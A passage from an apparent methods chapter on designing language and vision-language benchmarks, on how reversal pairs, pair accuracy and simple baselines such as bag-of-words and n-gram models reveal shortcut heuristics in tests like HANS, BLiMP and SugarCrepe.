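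The designer can instead make the reversal the wrong option. Suppose a model reads a story in which a dog chews a bone, or sees a picture of it, and has to choose between "the dog chewed the bone" and "the bone chewed the dog". The two options contain the same words, so a bag-of-words baseline scores 50%. But a model that knows about dogs and bones can choose correctly without the story or picture. It would be following the *plausibility heuristic*, which means choosing the reading that best fits world knowledge, regardless of the sentence or story.

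The table gives the expected scores of a system that follows only this heuristic.

| Use of the reversal | Kind of reversal | Score when the normal version is right | Score when the reversed version is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are items | Absurd | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both versions are items | Plausible | about 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| Reversal is always the wrong option | Absurd | 100% | never occurs | 100% |
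| Reversal is always the wrong option | Plausible | about 50% | never occurs | about 50% |

Designers should make reversals plausible even when both versions are items. The heuristic alone scores 50% overall even with absurd reversals, but few models follow a single rule. Suppose a model uses word order to work out the roles in 40% of pairs and relies on plausibility for the rest. If the reversals are absurd, it gets every normal sentence right and 40% of the reversed ones. If they are plausible, it has to guess on the remaining 60% of pairs, and scores about 70% on both versions.

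The overall score is 70% in both cases, but the absurd reversals make the separate scores misleading. An evaluator who tried only the normal sentences would see a perfect score. An evaluator who tried only the absurd ones would see 40%, which is below chance, and might conclude that the model can't use word order, although it did so in four pairs out of ten. A low score on absurd sentences is also hard to interpret because a reader may reasonably assume that "the bone chewed the dog" is a mistake. With plausible reversals, a model has no such reason to override the literal meaning, so its errors are better evidence that it didn't work out the roles.

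### How much an odd reversal gives away

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) measured the size of this giveaway by testing how often five models could pick the more believable sentence in a reversal pair, with no story or question to guide them. The models ranged from BERT, released in 2018, to MPT, released in 2023. A model was right if it gave the more believable sentence the higher probability.

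In 128 pairs, a person acted on a thing, as in "the teacher bought the laptop", and the reversal was usually impossible. In another 129, both participants were people or animals and the reversal was only unlikely, as in "the boy tutored the nanny". In a further 134 pairs, both versions were believable, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the quarterback kissing the cheerleader.

| Reversed version | Models preferring the normal version | People preferring the normal version |
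|---|---|---|
| Mostly impossible | 93–98% of pairs | 100% |
| Unlikely | 74–84% of pairs | 95% |
| Believable | similar scores for both versions | similar scores for both versions |

Kauf and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned which events are likely, so for them a high score was a success. In a test of reading comprehension, the same figures estimate how well a model could do without reading the passage if the reversal were always the wrong option. It would be right more than nine times in ten with impossible reversals, and about three times in four with unlikely ones. (The human score of 100% is partly built in, because the researchers dropped participants who hadn't rated the possible events in this group at least one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than the impossible ones.)

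Even small models can often recognize impossible reversals. Four simpler systems identified between 66% and 90% of them. These systems included a small neural network trained on a million words and a method that counted which nouns occur as subject or object of each verb. On the unlikely reversals, only one of the four beat chance, with 62%. Among seven larger models that read from left to right, accuracy on unlikely reversals rose steadily with size. Newer models may therefore be better than older ones at ruling out a wrong option just because it is unlikely.

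In all these pairs the right sentence described a typical event, so the models may have preferred it because they recognised what is typical, without distinguishing the possible from the impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by changing one word at a time. For example, a doctor typically discovers the cure for a disease. A guest could conceivably discover it, but a stamp or a medication could not, although *medication* fits the topic. The study tested 154 such sentence pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin on 35 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants.

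The models usually preferred typical events to impossible ones, but less often when the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence was odd and contained an unrelated word, while the impossible one contained a related word. For example, an explorer gave a car a parking ticket in the possible sentence, and a brake gave it one in the impossible sentence. Every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

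Related words can't explain the results on reversals, because both versions contain the same words. To prefer "the teacher bought the laptop" to "the laptop bought the teacher", a model must be sensitive to word order. But that sensitivity may be shallow, because the model could rely only on the fact that words for people usually come before *bought*.

### Checking that both versions are plausible

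Kauf and colleagues checked plausibility directly by asking people to rate each sentence from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible), and got at least 18 usable ratings per sentence. They divided the sentences into lists that each contained only one version of an item, so that participants were less likely to compare the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two versions was 0.78 for pairs with mostly impossible reversals and 0.38 for pairs with unlikely ones.

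A designer who wants plausible reversals needs both versions to get high ratings as well as nearly equal ones, since two nonsensical sentences would also get nearly equal ratings.

Language models can screen many more sentences than people can. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, relied on one to build their dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. They took questions from the website Quora and sentences from Wikipedia, and created reordered versions in several steps:

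1. A program labelled each word or phrase by type, such as adjective, person or location.
2. It refilled every position with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence. "Flights from New York to Florida" could become "flights from Florida to New York".
3. A language model scored the results. The researchers kept the best new sentence $s'$ only if its log probability was no more than 3 below that of the original $s$:

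$$\log P(s') \ge \log P(s) - 3.$$

4. People read each new sentence without seeing the original, and accepted it, corrected it or rejected it.
5. Five people judged whether the original and the new sentence meant the same. The researchers kept the pair if at least four of them agreed.

If the logarithms are natural, the third step allows a new sentence to be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a new sentence that passed the automatic steps, and about 88% of those also passed the human check.

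The reordered sentences in this dataset have to be plausible because the model's task is to say whether two sentences are paraphrases. If the reordered sentences were nonsense, the model could answer "no" whenever one sentence looked odd, without comparing the two. The fifth step is needed because swapping two words can leave the meaning much the same. One pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five judges said the meaning had changed and two said it hadn't, so the pair was no use as a test item.

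A language model's probabilities are a poor substitute for human ratings when designers check plausible reversals, most of which involve two people. In the study by Kauf and colleagues, the correlation between the probabilities and the ratings averaged 0.59 for pairs with a person and a thing, but only 0.17 for pairs with two people or animals.

The probabilities that models assign to the two versions are still worth checking, because a large difference gives models a possible shortcut even if people find both versions equally believable.

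A recent list of control sentences needs both kinds of check. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses 56 pairs of reordered sentences, which differ a good deal:

- Some are believable both ways, such as "The writer inspired the reader" and "The reader inspired the writer".
- Some have an odd reversal, such as "The patient examined the doctor".
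- Some have an absurd one, such as "The bread cut the knife" or "I put the cabinet in the dishes".
- "She gave a book to him" and "She gave him a book" don't swap any roles and mean the same.
- "The magnet attracted the metal" and "The metal attracted the magnet" swap the roles but could describe the same event.
- "She passed him the salt" and "He passed her the salt" swap the roles, but their pronouns differ, so they don't have the same bag of words.

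The mixture probably did little harm in the original study, which didn't score any answers. The researchers measured how far a model's internal representation of a word shifts when the word changes meaning, as *bank* does between rivers and money. They used the reordered sentences to measure the shift when only the word's position or role changes. In the middle layers of a small Llama model, the median distance was 0.546 for words with two meanings and 0.223 for the reordered sentences. Absurd contexts would probably increase the distance for reordered sentences if they affected it at all, so they can't easily explain why it is the smaller of the two. Anyone who reused the list to test whether a model correctly identifies who did what would first have to remove most of the pairs.

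### What models have done with reversals

When Zhang and colleagues trained models on ordinary Quora question pairs, the models learned to label almost any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. This rule usually worked on the training data, because only 20% of the roughly 1,000 Quora pairs with identical bags of words differed in meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ordinary Quora pairs and on pairs with reordered words, before and after the researchers added about 12,000 reordered pairs to the training data.

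| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | Reordered pairs, before | Reordered pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DecAtt, which matches words regardless of position | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31% of the reordered Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. Before the extra training, all the models scored close to 31%. Afterwards, BERT and DIIN scored well above 69%, which is good evidence that they had learned to use word order. DecAtt's score doubled, but only to about 69%, which doesn't show that it had learned anything about order because always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about the same.

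For the same reason, a system that ignores word order could score higher than the bag-of-words model's 30.0%. It could score 69% by always answering "not a paraphrase". The bag-of-words model encodes single words and adjacent word pairs, and answers "paraphrase" if the encodings of the two sentences are similar enough, which they nearly always are when the sentences have the same words. The labels are more even in the Wikipedia part of the dataset, where 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases. There the bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", and BERT scored 90.4%.

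In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on reversals without training it on them. The test used 88 unfinished sentences from a study of human brain responses, in pairs that swapped two nouns. One pair was "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". The word *served* fits the first much better than the second, so Ettinger checked whether BERT gave it a higher probability after the first. Both contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give *served* the same probability after each.

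The smaller version of BERT preferred the right order in 75.0% of cases and the larger version in 86.4%. With only 44 sentence pairs, the standard error at chance would be about 7.5 points, so even 75.0% is more than three standard errors above 50%. BERT's predictions therefore depended on who was doing what to whom, or at least on which noun came first.

When Ettinger counted only cases in which the probabilities differed by more than 0.01, the scores fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. People were much more sensitive to the swap. The share who completed the sentence with the word in question differed by an average of 0.233 between the right order and the wrong one. But a fixed margin can exclude large relative changes in the probability of unlikely words. A rise from 0.002 to 0.011, for example, would be more than fivefold but would not meet the criterion.

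The reversed sentences are also odd, which makes BERT's mistakes harder to explain. Both versions of BERT ranked *served* first even for what the customer had done to the waitress, though with much lower probability than in the normal order. A model could fail here because it confuses the roles, or because it has learned little about what customers do to waitresses. Ettinger favours the second explanation, a weakness in knowledge of events or of what the roles imply, since BERT could usually distinguish the two orders. The original study had found something similar in people. An early electrical brain response, about 400 milliseconds after a word, was much the same for both orders, although people with time to think completed the sentences differently.

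The two sizes of BERT also seemed to use the nouns differently. Ettinger replaced one noun at a time with a vague word, *one* or *other*, and checked whether people's favourite completion was still among BERT's top five predictions. For the larger version, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.2% without the object and to 21.6% without the subject. For the smaller version, it fell less, from 27.3% to 26.1% and 22.7%. The smaller BERT may have been predicting many verbs from a single noun.

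Denning and colleagues avoided odd reversals so that models couldn't use plausibility to work out who did what. The four models they tested treated "the lawyer saved the author" as closer to its reversal than to the passive sentence with the same meaning. The researchers attribute this to syntax having a stronger influence than roles. Word overlap might explain it equally well, because the reversal has the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*.

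In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. If all the sentences had been simple actives and passives, a classifier could have succeeded without any information about roles, even with plausible reversals, by comparing the order of the nouns and checking which sentence contained *by*. The researchers therefore wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 constructions, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

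Among the models' hidden units, those in one layer of GPT-2 gave the best result, with an average accuracy between 59% and 67%. The score varied from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers had held out, so the classifier had probably learned something about particular constructions. One of BERT's attention heads reached a higher accuracy, 79%, which stayed about the same however much the constructions differed. In this head, the verb and the object being given both put more weight on the giver than on the receiver.

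For comparison, 70.3% of people rated the pair with the same roles as more similar than the pair with opposite roles. This shows only how often the roles affected their judgement of similarity. It doesn't measure how well people understand such sentences, since nobody asked them who gave what to whom.

### Letting the context decide

Believable reversals are not always available. It is hard to think of one for a sentence about a fox chasing a rabbit, for example. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, get round this by judging a sentence only against itself. Each item has two contexts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and two target sentences, $T_1$ and $T_2$. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The targets say that the piano is now to Ali's right or to Ali's left. A model passes if

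$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1).$$

Each comparison uses the same target in two contexts, so a model that ignores the context gives it the same probability both times. The plausibility heuristic therefore can't decide the answer, even if one target is much more believable than the other.

Some items use reversals in both places. In one template, one person pays another a salary, or the roles are swapped, and each target names one of them as the other's boss. A program fills in the names. The full set has 4,374 items from 11 areas of everyday knowledge, such as social relations, physical interactions and space.

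Of 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the best scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. The models did worst on spatial relations, averaging 62%, compared with 96% for people. Changing the names and objects, which shouldn't matter, moved some models' scores by up to seven points. Both this study and the one by Michaelov and colleagues used open models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do at the end of 2026.

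A bag-of-words baseline that summed the word vectors in each sentence scored 39%, below the 50% expected from chance. This is probably because the two contexts in some items contain the same words in a different order. The baseline gives both contexts the same similarity to the target, and a tie counts as wrong because the test requires a strict inequality.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that human ratings can be wrong. In one item, a bakery is north of Chao, Chao turns around, and the target sentence is that the bakery is now south of Chao. Participants often rated this as plausible, although turning around doesn't change whether the bakery is north or south of Chao. In other cases, a filler spoiled an item. "Chao cannot see the cooler" is plausible if the cooler is inside something, but less so if it is inside a car, because cars have windows.

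When Ivanova and colleagues had models rate plausibility from 1 to 5 instead of comparing probabilities, many models gave everything the same rating. The researchers had decided in advance to give half a point for a tie, so these models still scored 50%. Without that rule, the best model on this version of the task, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, fell to 59%, and a smaller model, MPT-7B, fell to 2%. The way an evaluator gives credit within a pair can therefore affect the score more than the choice of model does.

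### Pair accuracy

*Pair accuracy* is the share of matched pairs in which a model answers both members correctly. Let $b$ be the share of pairs with both answers right and $o$ the share with exactly one right. Then

$$\text{item accuracy} = b + \frac{o}{2}, \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = b.$$

Two models with the same item accuracy can therefore have very different pair accuracy. Suppose that each of two models knows both answers in 40% of pairs, and that there are two possible answers to each item. The first model guesses separately on every remaining item. It gets half of those items right, but both members of only a quarter of the pairs:

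$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70 \quad\text{(items)}, \qquad 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55 \quad\text{(pairs)}.$$

The second model gives the same answer to both members of each remaining pair. Since the right answers are opposite, it gets exactly one right. It also scores 70% on items, but only 40% on pairs.

This is useful with reversals because a system that ignores word order can't tell the two members apart. If it has a fixed answer for each bag of words, it gets 50% of items right and no pairs at all. If it chooses at random, giving one answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, it gets both members right with probability

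$$p(1-p) \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

A bag-of-words system can therefore reach a pair accuracy of at most 25%, and only by tossing a fair coin for each item. Both models in the example score higher, so both must have used word order.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied pair scoring to pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", *it* refers to the trophy. If *small* replaces *large*, *it* refers to the suitcase. The two sentences are a matched pair with opposite answers, though they differ by a changed word rather than a role reversal. Experts wrote the few hundred sentences in the original Winograd set, and crowd workers wrote the larger WinoGrande set.

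The researchers tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. The last two columns of the table show the pair accuracy expected from the model's item accuracy if it reliably solved some pairs and, on the rest, either answered at random or gave both twins the same answer.

| Test | Items right | Pairs right | Pairs expected with guessing | Pairs expected with same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
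| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.0% |

Elazar and colleagues take the drops of 10 and 13 points as a sign that the usual scoring overstated the model's ability. But some drop is inevitable, because pair accuracy can't exceed item accuracy and chance falls from 50% to 25%. On WinoGrande, the pair score is about what one would expect from a model that could solve 43% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, so it adds little information beyond the item score.

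On the Winograd schemas, pair scoring reveals more. The result matches the pattern of identical answers almost exactly. There were 136 pairs, and RoBERTa failed 28 of them, each time by getting one twin right and the other wrong. In other words, it chose the trophy both times, or the suitcase both times, and the change from *large* to *small* made no difference to its choice. (The comparison covers only sentences that have a twin. WinoGrande sentences without one seem to be easier, since RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set.)

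The pattern was stronger in models that weren't trained on the task. Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with its correct referent, hid the word that differs between the twins, and had six models choose the missing word. For example, the models had to decide whether the trophy is too large or too small, and then do the same for the suitcase. On WinoGrande, they got 53% to 59% of items right, but got both items right in only 8% to 21% of pairs.

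The researchers describe this as random performance, but the models were more systematic than that, since independent guesses would have got 25% of pairs right. Their scores imply that they chose the same word for both twins, regardless of which object the sentence was about, in 76% to 90% of pairs. Guessing would produce this in half of them.

One untrained model, the largest version of ALBERT, did much better on the original Winograd schemas, getting 78.8% of items and 57.6% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues are cautious about this result because of two partial-input baselines they ran with the trained RoBERTa. In one, they deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and offered the candidates only as answer options. RoBERTa should have had to guess, which gets 25% of pairs right, but it got 31.1% on WinoGrande and 40.4% on the Winograd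 schemas.

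## Shortcuts that survive a bag-of-words control

A model that scores above the bag-of-words ceiling must have used word order, but it may have used very little of it. Suppose a test consists of reversal pairs, such as "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse", and the task is to identify who made the call. A system that ignores order scores 50%, while the rule "the first noun is the doer" scores 100%. The rule works even when both versions are plausible, because it ignores plausibility.

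To detect this rule, a designer has to add sentences in which the first noun is not the doer, but other simple rules may get those sentences right. The table shows whether each of three rules correctly picks the nurse or the doctor as the caller.

| Sentence | First noun | Last noun before the verb | Noun after *by*, or else the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the doctor. | right | right | right |
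| The doctor was called by the nurse. | wrong | wrong | right |
| It was the doctor that the nurse called. | wrong | right | wrong |
| The nurse by the doctor called the porter. | right | wrong | wrong |

The rule that looks for *by* would score 100% on a test with only the first two kinds of sentence. With all four kinds in equal numbers, each rule scores 50%. A model might still combine several rules, one for each construction. The more constructions it handled this way, the harder it would be to distinguish its rules from knowledge of grammar.

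Some shortcuts need only neighbouring words. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that their sequence models just attached each negation to the next verb. An *n-gram model* predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of short sequences in its training text. It usually gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks" because "dogs bark" is more common, but it can't connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier.

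### Word overlap

In SNLI, a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise is nearly always entailed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models rely on this. They defined three heuristics, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This wrongly gets from "the doctor was paid by the actor" to "the doctor paid the actor".
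- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly gets from "the doctor near the actor danced" to "the actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This wrongly gets from "if the artist slept, the actor ran" to "the artist slept".

The first heuristic ignores word order, so a bag-of-words baseline that takes both sentences as input can use it. The other two depend on which words are next to each other, so such a baseline can't detect when they apply.

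McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect models to learn these heuristics. They counted 2,158 items in the MultiNLI training data that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation and still keep the overlap heuristic.

HANS has 30,000 items from 30 templates. Half of the items are entailments, but following the heuristics always gives the answer "entailment". The researchers took most of the nouns and verbs from sentences by Ettinger and colleagues, so that models couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was odd. Of the four models they tested, all trained on MultiNLI, DecAtt ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The figures are percentages of correct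 answers.

| Test | DecAtt | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
| Overlap, entailed | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Overlap, not entailed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Constituent, entailed | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

BERT averaged about 55% over the six parts of HANS, close to chance, but the separate scores show that it mostly answered "entailment". When the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge", BERT got 0% right. It did better on some other templates, including 39% on those where the premise joined two nouns with *and*.

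These scores fit the heuristics closely, but they don't show which one a model follows, because a model that relies only on word overlap will fail all three kinds of item. DecAtt can't be using a narrower heuristic, since it has no access to word order. ESIM could be, but its scores are almost the same as DecAtt's.

People didn't show the same pattern. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with 75% on entailed items and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97%.

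McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates. BERT now scored 100% on every part. It could have memorised the templates, so the researchers also left some out of the training data and tested BERT on those. The results varied widely. When BERT had trained only on passive premises with a false hypothesis, it scored 0% on passive premises with a true one. It also scored 0% when the two were swapped. It had probably learned a new shortcut of giving every passive premise the label that passives had in training.

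DecAtt's results after retraining also show that a model can score well on HANS while ignoring word order. Among the non-entailed items, DecAtt still got only 26% of the overlap items right, but it got 74% of the subsequence items and 100% of the constituent items. It also did well on the entailed items, so its average over the six parts was 81%. Single words are enough to predict the answer in the constituent items, because *unless* and *probably* occur in premises that don't entail the hypothesis, while *because* and *certainly* occur in those that do. A model trained on HANS-like items therefore has to beat 81%, not just 50%, before its score is evidence that it uses word order.

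### Simple baselines on tests of grammar

Unlike HANS, which was designed around named heuristics, many tests of grammar are designed around the ability they are meant to measure. Their designers take success as evidence of that ability without checking what a simpler system would score. Kodner and Gupta (2020) examined one such test in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*.

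Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had designed it in 2019, borrowing a method from psychology. People who have just read a sentence with a certain structure are less surprised by the next sentence with that structure. The researchers took LSTMs, networks that read text word by word, and briefly trained them further on 20 sentences of one type. They then measured how far this lowered the networks' surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability they assign) on 50 new sentences. Two of the seven types were:

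- The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers.
- The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers.

Surprisal fell more for new sentences of the same type than for sentences of other types. Prasad and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks represented the sentences' structure.

Kodner and Gupta got a similar result from n-gram models that used sequences of at most four words. Surprisal fell more for the same type in six of the seven cases. One possible reason is that "that the" occurs in sentences like the first example but not in those like the second, so a model can learn to predict one type from two neighbouring words.

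Their other baseline used the original LSTMs but scrambled the words within each of the 20 sentences before the extra training, leaving the test sentences in normal order. The same-type effect was again larger in six of seven cases, although the scrambled sentences had no structure to learn. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word choice was responsible. Every sentence had to make sense, so the verbs within one type were probably similar. The two baselines also failed on different sentence types. The n-gram models failed on one kind of passive relative clause, where the scrambled training had its largest relative effect.

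Both effects were smaller than the original one. But Prasad and colleagues had not said how large an effect would count as evidence of syntax, and the baselines mostly met their criterion of a significant difference too. Kodner and Gupta propose that word sequences and word similarity together account for the full effect in the LSTMs, but they didn't test this with a baseline that combined the two. The LSTMs may have represented syntax, but the test is weak evidence that they did.

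The same problem affects larger benchmarks. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Zorro has 23 similar sets with a simpler vocabulary, for models that learn from speech to children. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) compares BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on such speech, with two 5-gram models trained on the same text, one using words and the other using only parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

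BabyBERTa averaged 78.9% on Zorro, compared with 63.4% for the word model and 57.6% for the part-of-speech model. But at least one of the simple models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets. On BLiMP, this happened on 23 of the 67 sets according to the researchers' table, or 21 according to their text.

They also counted how often at least one of the two 5-gram models was right on a Zorro pair, which was 83.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks. Two models with those scores and unrelated errors would reach

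$$1 - (1 - 0.634)(1 - 0.576) \approx 0.845,$$

and two coins would reach 75%. No system could get the combined score without knowing which of the two models to believe.

Hand-written rules did much better, averaging 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. For each set, the researchers wrote a simple rule that used no sentence structure. The rule for one set in Zorro was "choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*", and for another it was "choose the sentence with *more* or *fewer*". The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote the rules, whereas a language model must rank the sentences without being told what is being tested. So the scores show how much of each benchmark can be solved without grammar, but they are not evidence that models solve it that way.

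Six BLiMP sets test whether a verb agrees with its subject, but they differ in which shortcuts they rule out, and an average over all six hides this. In four of them the subject is right next to the verb, and a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news does nearly as well as neural networks. In the other two, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The 5-gram model scores far below chance on these two, so a network that succeeds must have connected words over a longer distance. It could still be using the rule "agree with the first noun", because the subject always comes first in these sets.

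Evaluations need a baseline even when their sentences are varied. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend sentences handwritten by linguists, which are more varied and natural. But on a collection of these, a model that looked at three words at a time did about as well as the BabyBERTa models, once the researchers had corrected its scores for sentence length and word frequency.

### Testing meaning with invented words

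*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether a model can interpret a sentence, while grammar tests check whether it can identify the acceptable one. The benchmark has about 43,000 items covering nine constructions. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, and "Anna bought Lisa a gift" implies that Anna gave it. Each item follows a sentence like these with two statements about it, and the model should assign the higher probability to the correct one. On a sample of 896 items, the majority answer of three native speakers was right 96.7% of the time.

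Oba and Sugawara controlled for shortcuts in two ways. They swapped the participants so that a model couldn't succeed by always picking the same name. They also asked about both roles, such as who gave the gift and who received it, because a model that always picks the first noun gets 100% on one question and 0% on the other.

Oba and Sugawara used these checks to follow two OLMo 2 models through training. At first the models were close to guessing, so their scores on the two questions differed little. The gap then grew, and late in training it shrank as accuracy improved. They think the models relied on shortcuts in the middle stage, such as choosing the first or the nearest noun. On BLiMP, the same models reached roughly 80% after about 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two afterwards, while their CxMP scores kept rising.

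A model can also use familiar words as a shortcut, since it may know that teachers usually do the teaching. To remove this shortcut, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones, but kept words like *the* and endings like *-ed*. The method follows a 2006 experiment in which people interpreted sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." The scores of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters dropped markedly on all four constructions, to slightly above chance. Much of its success with real words must therefore have depended on their familiarity.

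Invented words don't remove shortcuts based on position, however. In all four constructions, the first participant gives, moves or causes something, and the second is affected. A model that followed the rule "the first noun is the doer and the second is not" would answer both questions correctly whether or not the words were real. The test would need passives and other constructions that reverse the order to rule this out. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because invented words make strange input. Only the Llama model was tested with them. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly with real words.

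### Captions chosen without the picture

Some models that handle both images and text, such as the widely used CLIP family, score how well a caption fits an image. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reported that most models still matched images with captions almost as well after the words in every caption were shuffled. The standard matching tests therefore didn't require models to use word order.

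In the ARO benchmark, a model sees an image and has to choose between two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", or "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same caption with the adjectives swapped. In two further tests, it has to find the original caption among four reorderings. On relations such as *eating* and *behind*, most models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. On attributes, CLIP scored 62% and BLIP scored 88%, but BLIP still gave an 81% probability to the grass eating the horse.

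Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a remedy, now called NegCLIP, which trains CLIP on reordered captions as wrong answers. Scores on ARO rose considerably.

But a reader can reject a caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that received only the captions. One, Vera, estimates whether a statement is plausible, and the other estimates whether it is grammatical. The table compares the better of these two with the best of 17 CLIP models on each part of ARO.

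| ARO test | Chance | Best CLIP model | Better text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50.0 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| Attributes | 50.0 | 63.4 | 82.6 |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20.0 | 44.9 | 74.3 |
| Word order, Flickr captions | 20.0 | 52.5 | 76.3 |

This doesn't undermine the original finding about CLIP. If a shortcut was available and CLIP still scored near chance on relations, it failed to use either the picture or the shortcut. But high scores are in doubt, especially NegCLIP's improvement, because NegCLIP could have learned to avoid odd captions. Hsieh and colleagues found evidence that it had. On captions made by the older methods of swapping words, training with swapped captions raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5%. On SugarCrepe, their new benchmark, it raised accuracy on swaps only from 70.8% to 76.2%.

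SugarCrepe has 7,512 items, each with one right and one wrong caption. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions by adding, replacing or swapping something in the right one, with instructions to keep them sensible and fluent. People removed any that still described the image. The final step balanced the rest. For each of the two text-only models, the researchers calculated the score gap

$$g = M(T_{\text{right}}) - M(T_{\text{wrong}}),$$

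where $M$ is the model's score for a caption. They placed every item on a grid according to its two gaps, and threw out items until each square held as many as the square with the opposite gaps. For every item on which a model preferred the right caption by some margin, there was now another on which it preferred the wrong caption by about the same margin.

Both text-only models then scored between 49% and 50%. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected the items to make these two models fail. The result doesn't show how well another model could do without the picture.

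In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tried some others as part of a review of 17 benchmarks. One was Llama 2, which chose the caption it gave the higher total probability. Another was a captioning model that received no image at test time. It had been further trained on captions from COCO, the collection that SugarCrepe's correct captions come from.

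| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP | Llama 2, text only | Captioning model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
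| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

Llama 2 did so well on added objects and attributes because the wrong caption is longer, and every extra word lowers a text's total probability. When the researchers divided by length, its score on added objects fell to 16.3%. That score is just as much evidence of a shortcut, because choosing the *less* probable caption by this measure would be right 83.7% of the time.

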